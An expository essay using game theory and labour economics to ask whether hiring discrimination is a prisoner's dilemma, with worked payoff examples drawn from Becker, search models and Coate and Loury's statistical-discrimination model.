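# Is discrimination in hiring a prisoner's dilemma?

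## The claim and the games it could describe

Discrimination in hiring means choosing workers by a group they belong to, such as a race, sex, caste or ethnicity, instead of by what they can do. Some employers have done this openly. American newspapers in 1960 were full of advertisements for workers of a given race, sex and age, and Donohue (2005) reports in *The Law and Economics of Antidiscrimination Law* that such advertisements remained common in countries with no law against them.

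Economists usually classify discrimination by motive. Taste-based discrimination is unequal treatment that comes from an employer's, co-worker's or customer's dislike of a group. Statistical discrimination is the use of group membership as a clue to an applicant's productivity, which the employer cannot observe directly, and it requires no dislike of the group. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (Onuchic, 2023) describes a model that the economist Edmund Phelps published in 1972, in which an employer sees an imperfect test score and estimates ability by taking a weighted average of that score and the mean of the applicant's group. The weight on the score is V/(V + E), where V is the variance of ability within the group and E is the variance of the test's error. If V and E are equal, the weight is one half, and the employer estimates the ability of an applicant who scores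 70 at 65 if the group's mean is 60, but at 60 if the mean is 50.

Lawyers and economists disagree about whether that last case counts as discrimination. Donohue explains that an economist who finds that a pay gap matches a real gap in average productivity will say there is no discrimination, while American federal law forbids employers to judge an individual by a group's average, even if the average is accurate. Sunstein, in *Why Markets Don't Stop Discrimination*, uses the everyday meaning, which is treating a person differently because of his or her group membership. That meaning covers both motives and is the one that matters here.

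The claim is that exclusion can benefit each employer who practises it and still leave employers, workers or society worse off than if every employer had stopped. This sounds like the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known problem in game theory (the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose).

McAdams (1995), in *Cooperation and Conflict*, gives the standard story of the prisoner's dilemma. A prosecutor holds two prisoners and offers each the same bargain. If both stay silent, each serves one year. If only one confesses, the confessor goes free and the other serves five. If both confess, each serves three. Confessing shortens a prisoner's sentence whatever the other does, from one year to none if the other stays silent and from five years to three if the other confesses. So both confess and serve three years each, although they would have served one year each if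 both had stayed silent.

Game theorists label the four payoffs with letters. T (temptation) is the payoff from defecting while the other player cooperates, R (reward) comes from mutual cooperation, P (punishment) from mutual defection, and S (the sucker's payoff) from cooperating while the other defects. A prisoner's dilemma is any game in which T > R > P > S. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, because T is greater than R and P is greater than S. But R is greater than P, so when both defect, each does worse than if both had cooperated.

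Mutual confession is an equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by changing only their own choice. If we count only the two prisoners, it is also Pareto-worse than mutual silence, meaning worse for at least one person and better for nobody. The prosecutor benefits from mutual confession but isn't counted as a player. In hiring, leaving out people who benefit from the outcome matters a good deal.

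### Four games between two employers

The games below are illustrations set in an imaginary town with two employers. Each employer can judge applicants from an excluded group individually or turn them all away. The numbers are invented and represent profit, measured from an arbitrary zero.

| Game | Both judge individually | Only one judges individually | Both exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1 each | −1 for the one who judges, 2 for the rival | 0 each |
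| Coordination | 1 each | −3 for the one who judges, 0 for the rival | 0 each |
| Cartel | 1 each | 3 for the one who judges, 0 for the rival | 2 each |
| No dilemma | 1 each | 2 for the one who judges, 0 for the rival | 0 each |

**Prisoner's dilemma.** Judging applicants individually costs an employer 3, in interviews, tests and trial periods, and brings a benefit of 2 to each of the two employers. The benefit may be shared because people in the excluded group start to acquire skills once some employer is willing to consider them, and skilled workers can move to the other firm. The rival's 2 is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the decision maker. If both employers judge, each gets 2 + 2 − 3 = 1. If only one judges, it gets 2 − 3 = −1 and its rival gets 2. Excluding the group is therefore better for each employer whether the rival judges (2 against 1) or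 excludes (0 against −1), so both exclude and get 0. Each would like to free ride, which means enjoying a shared benefit without paying towards it.

The result holds only if the cost of judging applicants individually, here 3, is more than the benefit to the employer who pays it (2) and less than the benefit to both employers together (4). If the cost were 1, each employer would judge individually out of self-interest. If it were 5, the two employers would be better off if neither did. If the town had a single employer, that employer would receive the whole 4 and would willingly pay the 3. The claim therefore requires both that careful hiring is expensive and that enough of its benefit goes to competitors.

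**Coordination.** Suppose the cost is still 3, but each employer now receives 4 only if both judge individually, perhaps because nobody trains for years on the strength of one possible job. Both judging again gives 1 each, while an employer who judges alone loses 3. Each employer's best reply is to do what the other does, so the town has two equilibria. If both exclude and get 0, that is a coordination failure, meaning they are stuck in one equilibrium when a better one exists. Doubt about the rival is what holds an employer back. An employer who thinks the rival will judge individually with probability p expects 4p − 3 from doing the same, so judging is better than excluding whenever p is above three-quarters. In the prisoner's dilemma, confidence in the rival doesn't help, because judging always leaves an employer 1 worse off than excluding.

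Much of the theory of hiring fits this game. Basu (2017), in *Discrimination as Focal Point*, models a market in which different tasks complement one another, and finds that employers end up discriminating between groups that start out identical. Group identity gives them a focal point, an option that people settle on because they expect others to. Onuchic describes Kenneth Arrow's account of statistical discrimination, from the early 1970s, as a coordination failure, and the same applies to Coate and Loury's model in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, where a low opinion of a group comes true. The table simplifies by showing two rival firms, whereas in Coate and Loury's model the parties who fail to coordinate are employers and the workers of the disfavoured group.

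**Cartel.** Members of a cartel gain by jointly holding back from trades that each would profit from making alone. Suppose that by keeping the group's workers out of skilled jobs, the two employers keep them cheap to hire for unskilled ones. If both employers exclude the group from skilled jobs, each makes 2. If only one hires skilled workers from the group, that employer makes 3 and the other makes 0. If both do, each makes 1.

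The payoffs run 3 > 2 > 1 > 0, the order of a prisoner's dilemma, but the roles have swapped. Excluding is now cooperation, and hiring the excluded is defection. Calling this discrimination "a prisoner's dilemma" is correct about the payoffs but reverses the original claim, because the selfish employer now hires fairly and exclusion survives only if something disciplines selfish employers. McAdams, in whose theory whites reward one another with esteem for keeping to the rule, writes that "Whites do act like a cartel". Roithmayr (2007), in *Racial Cartels*, likewise describes members who must give up an immediate gain for a larger one later, and who are tempted to defect in the meantime.

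The difference between the two games is starker when they are repeated. Suppose the employers meet year after year, and each threatens to stop cooperating for good after the first defection. In both the prisoner's dilemma and the cartel game, cooperation then holds if each employer gives next year's profit at least half the weight of this year's. The same patience therefore sustains fair hiring in the prisoner's dilemma and exclusion in the cartel game.

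In one version of the game there is **no dilemma**, because an employer earns more by judging applicants individually, whatever its rival does. *How Bad Is Labor Market Discrimination, or Can Lakisha Catch a Break?*, part of an economics textbook from Macmillan, gives an example. If white workers cost $10 an hour and equally productive black workers cost $8, a firm with 100 employees can add $400,000 a year to its profits by hiring the black workers. In the table, the first employer to see this gains 2, and when both see it they bid the wage up and gain 1 each. Sunstein sums up this view as "bigots are weak competitors" before disputing it. The view goes back to the economist Gary Becker, whose 1957 theory held that prejudice costs the prejudiced employer money.

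A bigot cares about more than money. If we subtract 3 from an employer's payoff for having to work with people he dislikes, judging yields −1 alone and −2 if the rival does it too, so both employers exclude whatever the other does. That still isn't a prisoner's dilemma, because both prefer this result to the one where both judge. The claim requires both that each employer does better by excluding and that all of them would prefer a different outcome.

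### Worse for whom?

California's Fair Employment and Housing Act, which Donohue quotes, declares that employment discrimination harms "the interest of employees, employers, and the public in general". These are three claims, and one can be true while another is false.

In the table's prisoner's dilemma, mutual exclusion is Pareto-worse for the two employers, and the excluded applicants presumably lose as well. But workers from the favoured group have had the jobs to themselves. If some of them would lose a job or a raise under fair hiring, then exclusion is not Pareto-worse for the town, even though both employers would vote to end it. Theory alone doesn't settle whether these workers would lose. Onuchic points out that in Coate and Loury's model the favoured group is unaffected when the other group reaches a better equilibrium, but that in later work by Andrea Moro and Peter Norman, where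 the two groups' wages depend on each other, the favoured group may gain from the other's bad treatment.

In the cartel game the problem is more basic, because the excluded workers are not players and the table omits their payoffs. If we add these, again with invented numbers, the workers get 0 if both employers exclude them and 4 in total if both hire them. The town's total is then 4 under exclusion (2 + 2 + 0) and 6 under open hiring (1 + 1 + 4), so exclusion lowers it by 2. Yet neither state is Pareto-worse than the other, since each employer loses 1 if exclusion ends and the workers lose 4 if it continues. Cooter (1994), in *Market Affirmative Action*, described the outcome of such collusion in a passage quoted by Roithmayr: "the victims of discrimination are worse off, and the discriminators are better off". *Carolene Products* (2002), a law review article that applies game theory to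 the protection of minorities, similarly treats discrimination as an economic benefit that a majority extracts from a minority. Whether discrimination leaves people "collectively" worse off therefore depends on whether the word refers to the discriminators, who gain, or to the whole town, which loses.

The favoured group does not always gain as a whole, either. Roithmayr describes a case from January 1919, when white switchmen in Memphis demanded that the Yazoo and Mississippi Valley railroad dismiss its black switchmen and yard workers. The superintendent refused, and more than 650 men across the region joined the strike that followed. A year later the switchmen returned with their union's support, and the railroads gave in. The white workers got the jobs. The employers had to pay white workers more, although Roithmayr argues that in return they got lower wages for black workers and a reserve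 of strikebreakers. Whether "whites" gained depends on how these gains and losses are weighed, and a payoff table with only two employers would leave out the white switchmen who made the original demand.

McAdams compares discrimination to theft. The thief gains what the owner loses, but locks, alarms and burglars' tools are waste, so a society that permits theft is poorer. In the same way, he argues, a group that raises its standing by pushing another down gains no more than the victims lose, and the effort on both sides produces nothing. That would make discrimination inefficient when everyone is counted, but not a dilemma for the discriminator, who may benefit from it. It is a dilemma only if each group can do this to the other and both would prefer a truce. The players in that game are whole groups, though, and a large and wealthy majority that expects to win has little reason to want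 a truce.

### A loose label

Writers in law and economics are not careful about these distinctions, and mostly don't need to be. McAdams presents the prisoner's dilemma as the classic "collective action problem", in which everyone does better if some people act than if nobody does, but each person does better by not acting. He then applies the idea to the trouble whites have in getting other whites to keep discriminating. Roithmayr lists coordination, free riding and defection as separate troubles of a racial cartel, but "coordination" there means agreeing on rules, and the other two are both cases of T being larger than R. Onuchic uses "coordination failure" for Arrow's model and also for discriminatory norms, which are rules of exclusion that people follow because others punish those who break them. A reader of this literature can't tell from the words "collective action" alone whether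 exclusion results from successful cooperation or from a failure to cooperate.

No standard paper proves that hiring is a prisoner's dilemma, and the two surveys don't organise the field that way. Donohue sorts discriminators' motives into dislike, catering to others' dislike, gain from subordinating a group, and using a trait as a guide to something else. Onuchic sorts theories into taste-based, statistical and institutional. A general proof seems unlikely, because changing one or two entries in a payoff table can turn one game into another. A model can show at most that hiring has this structure if the employer bears certain costs but doesn't keep certain benefits.

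The label matters because different games call for different remedies. Cooter suggests prohibiting or undermining discriminatory cartels, supplying better information where employers rely on crude signals, and using tax subsidies where prejudice has external effects. With the payoffs above, a subsidy of slightly more than 1 for judging individually would be enough in the prisoner's dilemma, but the government would have to pay it forever. In the coordination game, it might take more than 3 to persuade an employer who expects the other not to judge individually, but the subsidy could end once both did. Paying cartel members to defect could also work, though it might be cheaper to stop whoever punishes the defectors.

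Watching employers turn people away will not reveal which game they are in. O’Leary (2025) models applicants who expect discrimination and change where they apply because of it, and finds equilibria in which applications and hiring look identical whether the employers dislike the group or merely lack information about it. The payoffs have to come from somewhere else. Three questions would separate the games:

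1. **Does exclusion pay the individual employer, given that others exclude?** In the prisoner's dilemma and the coordination game it does (0 against −1, and 0 against −3). In the cartel game it doesn't (2 against 3), unless somebody punishes the employer who breaks ranks, and with no dilemma it simply loses money.
2. **Who loses by it?** If employers as a body lose, the cartel story is in trouble. If they gain and only the excluded lose, then exclusion is a conflict between groups, and calling it a failure of cooperation gets the matter backwards.
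3. **Would an employer return to exclusion after everyone had stopped?** With both employers in the table judging individually, only the one in the prisoner's dilemma gains by going back alone, from 1 to 2. The coordinating employer would drop from 1 to 0. So would the former cartel member, who would need the rival to come along.

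## Models in which competition punishes the employer who discriminates

Becker held that prejudice costs the prejudiced employer money. In *The Economics of Discrimination*, he also argued that a group that discriminates lowers its own real income as well as its victims'. He worked out what happens when prejudiced and unprejudiced employers share a market.

### The marginal employer

Each employer in Becker's model has a discrimination coefficient, the amount he would pay to avoid employing one black worker for an hour. Black and white workers are equally productive, but to an employer with a coefficient of $3, a black worker who earns $18 feels as expensive as a white worker who earns $21. *Racial Discrimination in the Labor Market* (Lang and Lehmann 2011) shows that an employer therefore hires only black workers if the wage gap is larger than his coefficient and only white workers if it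 is smaller. He will hire both only if the gap equals his coefficient.

Suppose a town has ten employers with ten jobs each, and 100 workers, of whom 30 are black. White workers earn $20 an hour. The employers' coefficients are $0, $1, $2 and so on up to $9. It takes three employers to hire all the black workers, and these will be the three with the lowest coefficients, $0, $1 and $2. The wage gap must be at least $2, or the employer at $2 would rather hire white workers, and it can't exceed $3, or the employer at $3 would bid for black workers too. Say it settles at $2, so black workers earn $18.

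The employer at $2 is the marginal employer, the most prejudiced one the black workers still need, and his coefficient sets the wage gap. The town's average coefficient, $4.50, has no effect on wages. If 60 of the workers were black, they would need six employers and the gap would be at least $5. Lang and Lehmann describe a test of this by Kerwin Charles and Jonathan Guryan, who compared American states. Wage gaps were wider where black workers made up more of the population and where the least prejudiced tenth of respondents was more prejudiced. Neither the prejudice of the median respondent nor that of the most prejudiced was related to the gap.

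The town is also segregated, with three all-black firms and seven all-white ones. The unprejudiced employer saves $2 an hour on each of ten workers and so makes $40,000 more profit over a 2,000-hour year than an identical firm with white workers would. The employer at $9 willingly gives up the same $40,000.

So the first premise of the prisoner's dilemma fails, since an employer who cares only about profit does better by hiring the underpaid group. Prejudiced employers also lower the unprejudiced employer's labour costs by refusing to bid for black workers, whereas defection in a prisoner's dilemma harms the other players.

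The other half of the claim, that discriminators end up poorer, does hold here, but how much poorer depends on the relative sizes of the groups. In his Nobel lecture, *The Economic Way of Looking at Life*, Becker (1992) noted that American whites outnumbered blacks nine to one, so discrimination hardly lowered white incomes but could greatly reduce black incomes. In South Africa, where blacks outnumbered whites by four or five to one, discrimination hurt whites significantly, although some white groups gained. He thought this loss might explain why apartheid broke down. But a prejudiced employer in this model can recover his lost profit by hiring differently, without anyone else's cooperation.

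### Why such employers should disappear

If the unprejudiced employer in the town makes an extra $40,000 a year, he can use it to expand, and other people without prejudice have a reason to open firms. These employers compete for the 30 black workers until those workers also earn $20, which closes the wage gap. Competition in this model does not end segregation, because once wages are equal, prejudice costs the seven all-white firms nothing and they may survive.

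This was a problem for a theory meant to explain unequal pay. *Some Models of Racial Discrimination in the Labor Market* (Arrow, 1971) examined a simple model of this type and found that it correctly implied segregation but wrongly implied equal wages. According to Onuchic, Arrow's later version of the objection was that the theory neglects Darwinian principles, because if employers differ in prejudice, the unprejudiced ones should take over the market.

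Free-market writers draw a more optimistic conclusion from the same reasoning. Milton Friedman popularized it in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962). FEE's *In the Market, Discrimination is Expensive* (2016) adds that an employer with cheaper labour can undercut the discriminators' prices and put them out of business. An encyclopedia entry at Econlib gives the example of hot dog sellers who all collude in refusing to hire women. Women could then open their own stands and sell for less, though the entry concedes that this might take decades.

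The argument depends on new firms being free to enter, as its more careful advocates acknowledge. Epstein, in *Public Accommodations Under the Civil Rights Act of 1964*, supports the ban on discrimination by businesses open to the public where it offsets monopoly power, or where officials and private violence had kept out firms that would have served minority customers. He finds the ban much harder to justify for ordinary competitive businesses. On this view, long-lasting exclusion in a place where newcomers faced violence is not evidence against the argument. A reply, Law & Liberty's *Richard Epstein's Imperfect Understanding of Antidiscrimination Law*, accepts freedom of association as the general rule but calls him "strangely myopic about the cultural forces" that stop markets from working this way.

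Becker was more cautious than some of his followers. In his Nobel lecture he wrote that the outcome depends on how prejudice is distributed among potential employers and critically on firms' production functions, which describe how output changes as a firm adds workers and equipment. If a firm becomes less efficient as it grows, one unprejudiced employer can't simply take on all 30 workers. An employer may also exploit the underpaid group without raising that group's wages much. Foote et al. found that Ford profited from hiring black workers by placing them in hot, dangerous foundry jobs that other workers tended to quit. Field evidence is needed to show whether discriminating firms earn less, but even in theory competition can punish them slowly and only partially.

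### Prejudiced customers and co-workers

As Sunstein points out, Becker's theory also covers the tastes of co-workers and customers. Suppose a shop owner has no prejudice and could save $2 an hour by hiring a black salesperson, but would lose $3 an hour in profit from customers who went elsewhere. The owner makes more by excluding black applicants, and a competitor who hired fairly would lose money. *Market Discrimination and Groups*, a law article, likewise treats customer prejudice as a case where an employer must sacrifice real resources to be more inclusive.

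Co-workers can have the same effect. If nine white employees each want 50 cents an hour more to work beside a black colleague, hiring one costs the owner $4.50 an hour and saves $2. The owner could avoid this cost by hiring only black workers, so prejudice among co-workers leads to segregated firms but not necessarily to lower pay. Customers are harder to avoid. Lang and Lehmann expect black workers to end up in jobs where customers don't see them, and discrimination to last where customers know the worker's race, few firms can enter and prejudice is widespread. Becker came to regard employees and customers as "far more important sources of market discrimination than employers", and saw no reason for competition to remove this discrimination unless there were enough segregated firms and markets.

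Customer prejudice can create a prisoner's dilemma when a shop has a rival. Suppose each of two shops would gain 1 in profit by choosing among all applicants. If only one shop hires from the excluded group, prejudiced customers switch to the other shop, which gains 2 in profit while the first loses 2. If both hire from the group, these customers have nowhere else to go and keep buying. Each shop therefore gets 1 if both hire and 0 if both exclude. If only one hires, it gets −1 and its rival gets 2. These are the payoffs of the earlier prisoner's dilemma between two employers, so both owners exclude, although both would be better off if neither could.

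A lunch counter in the segregated South might have fitted this description. But the result holds only if customers would rather switch shops than go without. If they would stay at home, both shops could lose by hiring fairly, and exclusion would be profitable for them jointly as well as separately. The prejudiced customers also lose something when both shops hire fairly, so mutual exclusion is Pareto-worse only if we count just the shops.

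### How a few prejudiced firms lower every offer

In Becker's town, black workers can find the friendly employers at no cost. Black (1995), in *Discrimination in an Equilibrium Search Model*, dropped that assumption. Workers in his model meet employers at random and pay for each search. When they meet an employer, they learn the wage and how much they like the job, and they accept if the two together are worth more than searching again. Some employers refuse black workers outright.

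If c is the cost of a search and q is the share of employers who refuse black workers, a white worker pays c for each offer and a black worker pays c/(1 − q) on average, because some of his searches are wasted. That makes him less willing to turn an offer down. An employer who lowers a wage offer keeps more of what the worker produces but runs a greater risk of refusal. This risk is smaller with black applicants, so employers without any prejudice maximize their profits by offering them lower wages.

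Invented numbers can illustrate the size of the effect. Suppose every worker produces 20, a search costs 1.25, and a worker's liking for a job is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 10. An employer's most profitable offer to a white worker is then 15, and half of white applicants accept. If one employer in ten refuses black workers, a black worker spends about 1.39 on searching for each offer he gets. Unprejudiced employers offer him 14.73, and 53% of black applicants accept. The wage gap is 0.27, but the black worker is worse off by 0.54, because he also searches longer and settles for jobs he likes less. This illustrates Black's finding that wage gaps understate how much discrimination harms its victims.

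Exclusion is still unprofitable for the employer who practises it. In the example, an unprejudiced employer expects 2.78 from each black applicant and 2.50 from each white one, so a prejudiced employer gives up 2.78 every time he turns a black applicant away. Black's model adds that unprejudiced employers benefit from other employers' prejudice, and that the employers who hire black workers underpay them.

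The surveys differ on whether prejudiced firms would last. Onuchic writes that competition does not necessarily drive them out of such markets. Lang and Lehmann argue that prejudiced firms still earn less than their rivals, so enough unprejudiced entrants would drive them out, as in Becker's model. But they note that unprejudiced firms may not enter if hiring black workers makes it harder to recruit white ones. Employers in Black's model also make different offers by race, which is illegal in the United States, but Lang and Lehmann suspect that an average wage gap would remain if each firm had to offer everyone the same wage.

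### How a slight preference becomes a large wage gap

Lang, Manove and Dickens (2004), in *Racial Discrimination in Labor Markets with Posted Wage Offers*, start from that legal restriction. Each firm has one vacancy and advertises a wage that it must pay whomever it hires. Each worker sees all the wages and applies for one job. Employers' preference for white workers is so slight that it only breaks ties, but since all workers are about equally productive, every choice between a black and a white applicant is nearly a tie.

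The mechanism that Becker's critics rely on doesn't work when employers advertise a fixed wage. A black applicant can't offer to work for less than the posted wage, so an employer with applicants of both races saves nothing by choosing the black one. A black worker gets the job only if no white worker applies. If a job attracts one white applicant on average, an additional white applicant has a 63% chance of getting it and a black applicant has at most a 37% chance. A white worker would therefore give up at most 37% of the wage to avoid competing with white applicants, while a black worker would give up 63%.

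If a firm whose wage attracts both groups lowers that wage a little, it loses some white applicants but gains black applicants faster, because they now face less competition from white ones. Its wage bill and its risk of an empty post both fall, so it keeps lowering the wage until no whites apply. In equilibrium, some firms pay high wages and get only white applicants, and the rest pay low wages and get only black applicants.

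The table applies Lang and colleagues' formulas to an invented market with 100 white workers, 100 black workers and 285 firms, where a worker produces 100.

| | Everyone, if employers ignore race | White workers, if employers favour whites | Black workers, if employers favour whites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage | 69 | 58 | 37 |
| Chance of a job | 72% | 63% | 77% |
| Expected pay | 50 | 37 | 28 |

White workers also lose, because low wages for black workers draw firms into the low-wage part of the market and leave fewer firms competing for white workers. Average profit per firm rises from about 16 to 26, and total output falls by about 2%, because too many firms try to hire black workers and too few try to hire white ones.

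Employers therefore gain collectively from the discrimination, as they do in a cartel, but nobody has to enforce it. A firm can't do better by not discriminating, since Lang and colleagues assume that black workers won't believe an anonymous employer who promises to be fair. Even if no employer would discriminate, black workers who expect discrimination will avoid the high-wage jobs and never find out that they were wrong. The result is some waste and a conflict between the owners of firms and both groups of workers, not a prisoner's dilemma among employers.

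The model's results depend on several of its assumptions. If firms all have the same costs and investors will supply any amount of capital at the same price, new entrants compete the extra profit away. The segregated equilibrium also disappears if workers vary smoothly in how well they suit each job, with the same average and variation in both groups. Lang and Lehmann also question the assumption that each worker applies for only one job. If workers could apply for several, an employer might prefer a black applicant because other employers were less likely to hire him.

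### Which gaps the models can reproduce

Lang and Lehmann compared these theories with the outcomes of black and white men in the United States. After allowing for other differences, they put the wage gap at around 10%, with little or no gap among the most skilled. Black men's spells of unemployment lasted about 25% longer, and their unemployment rate was about double that of white men (9.1% against 4.5% among those aged 25 to 54 in 2008). Lang and Lehmann also wanted an explanation that didn't depend on most employers being strongly prejudiced, since surveys suggest that strong prejudice has become uncommon.

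Black's model can easily produce the wage gap. Using values they chose themselves, Lang and Lehmann got a 10% gap when only 10% of firms refused to hire black workers. The model has more trouble explaining the gap in how long workers are unemployed. In one data set, white high school graduates were out of work for a median of 22.15 weeks and black graduates for 29.05, which implies that at least 24% of jobs were at firms that wouldn't hire black workers. The true share would have to be higher, because black workers in the model accept offers more readily. When Audra Bowlus and Zvi Eckstein estimated a related model, it required more than half of all firms to be prejudiced, which Lang and Lehmann consider implausible.

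The posted-wage model has the opposite problem. It produces a large wage gap from mild prejudice, but black workers in the model find jobs sooner than white workers, as the table shows, when in reality they take longer. Lang and colleagues partly fixed this by assuming that some workers of each race are more patient than others, so that patient black workers compete with impatient white workers for the same jobs. In their example, black workers earn about 8% less than white workers and have an unemployment rate about 20% higher, while the actual black unemployment rate is about double the white rate.

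Longer spells of unemployment can't by themselves account for a doubled rate. Black men must also lose or leave jobs more often, and Lang and Lehmann concluded that no existing model explained the difference in unemployment rates. None of the search models explained why the wage gap vanishes among highly skilled workers, either. It is also hard to explain why black men's median earnings rose from 62% of white men's in 1987 to 77% in 2000 while the ratio of their unemployment rates barely moved.

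Murali and Yang (2025) made some progress on unemployment in *Macroeconomics of Racial Disparities*, using a search model with prejudiced and unprejudiced firms. Discriminatory hiring persists in the model because jobs and workers are hard to find. They estimate that discriminatory hiring accounts for 57% of the racial unemployment gap and 48% of the average wage gap.

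## Models in which low expectations of a group come true

In Becker's town, the underpaid workers were as productive as anyone else, so an employer without prejudice could profit by hiring them. He would lose that opportunity if the group's workers were less qualified on average. In the models below, the groups start out identical and no employer dislikes either of them, but one group becomes less qualified on average only because employers expect it to be. Economists call these expectations self-fulfilling because they change the group members' behaviour in ways that make the expectations come true.

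Arrow's *The Theory of Discrimination* (1971) moved the explanation of discrimination from employers' tastes to their beliefs. Economists usually cite the paper as Arrow (1973), the date of the revised version in Ashenfelter and Rees's *Discrimination in labor markets*.

*Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action* (Fang and Moro 2010) restates the model in a few equations. An employer can see a worker's race for free but must pay to test whether the worker has the skill for a better job. Suppose a skilled worker produces 100 and each test costs 10. If half of a group is skilled, the employer tests two people on average to find one skilled worker, which costs 20, and competition between employers pushes that worker's wage to 80. If only a fifth of the group is skilled, the employer tests five people at a cost of 50, and the wage is 50.

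Now suppose unskilled jobs pay 40. Training then raises pay by 40 in the first group and by 10 in the second. If training costs less than 40 for half the workers in each group, but less than 10 for only a fifth, then half of the first group and a fifth of the second will train, and each group's share of skilled workers will stay the same.

Fang and Moro find a flaw in this. An unskilled worker should never take the better job, because he earns nothing once the employer tests him and could have earned 40 elsewhere. Only skilled workers would then apply, and employers would have no reason to look at race.

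### Coate and Loury's model

In Arrow's model, employers pay skilled black workers less than skilled white workers for the same job, which is illegal in the United States and fairly easy to detect. In Coate and Loury's 1993 model, wages are equal, but employers can discriminate when choosing whom to put in the better job.

Their model has many employers and many more workers, who meet at random. Before meeting an employer, each worker decides whether to train. The cost of training varies from person to person, but the distribution of costs is the same in both groups. Employers can't see whether an applicant has trained, only the applicant's group and a score *s* between 0 and 1, which might come from a test, an interview or a trial period. Trained workers tend to score higher, but some untrained workers do well and some trained ones do badly.

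Let *p* be the share of the group that employers believe to have trained. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief in the light of new evidence, gives the probability *P* that an applicant with score *s* has trained:

*P* = *p* f(*s*) / [*p* f(*s*) + (1 − *p*) g(*s*)]

Here f(*s*) and g(*s*) are densities, which measure how common the score *s* is among trained and untrained workers, respectively. The employer hires a worker if *P* times the gain from a good hire is at least (1 − *P*) times the loss from a bad one. Since *P* rises with the score, he hires everyone whose score reaches a cutoff. He sets a lower cutoff when he believes a larger share of the group has trained.

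A worker wants the job whether or not he has trained, so he trains only to improve his chance of reaching the cutoff. His incentive is the value of the job multiplied by how much training raises that chance. The incentive is small if the cutoff is very high, because almost nobody reaches it, or very low, because almost everybody does. He trains if the incentive is at least his cost of training.

The model is in equilibrium when employers who believe that a share *p* of a group trains set a cutoff that gives exactly that share enough incentive to train. If several values of *p* satisfy this condition, two identical groups can end up with different shares trained.

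### A worked example

Suppose the score densities are 2*s* for trained workers and 2(1 − *s*) for untrained ones. The firm gains 1 from hiring a trained worker and loses 1 from hiring an untrained one, and the job is worth 1 to the worker. An employer then hires if *ps* is at least (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*), so his cutoff score is 1 − *p*. A trained worker reaches a cutoff *s* with probability 1 − *s*², and an untrained one with probability (1 − *s*)². The difference is 2*s*(1 − *s*), so the incentive to train is 2*p*(1 − *p*) when the cutoff is 1 − *p*.

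Training costs nothing for 20% of workers, 0.4 for another 40% and 1 for the remaining 40%. If employers believe that 20% have trained, they set the cutoff at 0.8 and the incentive to train is 0.32. That is less than 0.4, so only the 20% with no training cost train. If employers believe that 60% have trained, they set the cutoff at 0.4 and the incentive is 0.48. The workers with a cost of 0.4 then train too, which brings the share to 60%.

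| | Low equilibrium | High equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Share who train | 20% | 60% |
| Cutoff score | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Share who get the job | 10% | 65% |
| Employer's profit per applicant | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Payoff of a worker who trains for nothing | 0.36 | 0.84 |
| Payoff of a worker whose training costs 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| Payoff of a worker whose training costs 1 | 0.04 | 0.36 |

If two applicants from groups in different equilibria both score 0.6, the probability that they have trained is 27% for the first and 69% for the second, so the employer rejects the first and hires the second. He is right about both probabilities, and they would match his own records. He would be wrong only if he concluded that the first group was naturally less able. Coate and Loury think this mistake is common in real stereotyping, although their result doesn't depend on it.

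Small errors in employers' beliefs don't disturb either equilibrium. If employers facing the low group came to believe that 25% had trained, the incentive would rise only to 0.375, and the share would fall back to 20%. The tipping point is about 28%. If employers believed that 30% had trained, the incentive would be 0.42, and training would jump to 60%.

### Why this is a coordination failure

One employer can't move the low group to the high equilibrium. If he alone lowers his cutoff from 0.8 to 0.4, his profit per applicant falls from 0.04 to −0.12. His applicants decided whether to train before they could know that they would meet him instead of a stricter employer. So he gets the same applicants as before and hires too many untrained ones. Coate and Loury conclude that employers would have to act together, or the government would have to intervene.

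This resembles a prisoner's dilemma, but differs in what an employer would do if the others had already changed. The table shows one employer's profit per applicant, assuming that employer is too small to affect how many workers train.

| | Other employers use 0.4 | Other employers use 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| He uses 0.4 | 0.36 | −0.12 |
| He uses 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.04 |

If one employer alone went back to the strict cutoff, his payoff would fall from 0.36 to 0.20 because he would turn away good workers. In a prisoner's dilemma, it would rise. If the other employers drop the strict cutoff, an employer who keeps it still benefits (0.20 instead of 0.04), but he gains more by dropping it too. No employer would gain by leaving the better equilibrium on his own, so the worse one is a coordination failure.

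The low equilibrium is also Pareto-worse than the high one. Employers and every worker in the low group would do better in the high equilibrium, and the other group would lose nothing unless the two groups' wages depend on each other, as they do in Moro and Norman's version.

Half the employers could end the low equilibrium by using the cutoff of 0.4, provided workers knew about it. The average incentive would then be 0.40, just enough for the middle group to train. An employer who did half the town's hiring could therefore end it alone. Coate and Loury similarly expect that a single employer who understood how his standards affected his workers would experiment with those standards.

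Competition does less to reduce discrimination here than in Becker's model, because an employer who ignores the stereotype loses money on the workers he hires. Coate and Loury assume that all employers hold the same beliefs. They leave open what would happen if employers held different beliefs and workers could choose whom to work for.

Better contracts might end the low equilibrium even though competition can't. Suppose an applicant could promise to pay the employer slightly more than 1 if he turned out to be untrained. Only trained applicants would make the promise, so employers could hire everyone who made it, whatever they thought of the group. Training would then be worth the full value of the job, and the middle workers would train. The low equilibrium therefore requires that workers can't make such promises, perhaps because they lack the money or because no court could establish who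 had trained.

In the model, workers rather than employers do some free riding. A worker who trains raises employers' opinion of the whole group, but nobody pays him for that. In the high equilibrium, one more trained worker would bring workers and employers a total benefit of 2.64, but he would receive only 0.48 of it, so a worker whose training cost is 1 doesn't train. Coate and Loury note that because of this externality, training subsidies could raise efficiency in both groups, including the one that employers already think well of.

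### Why a quota can lower the incentive to train

The most direct remedy would be to make employers use the same cutoff for both groups, which would give both the same reason to train. But Coate and Loury point out that to enforce this, a regulator would have to see everything the employer sees. They give the example of an outsider judging whether a university applied the same standard in two tenure decisions. A regulator can more easily count who got the jobs, so Coate and Loury study a quota that makes employers hire the same proportion of each group.

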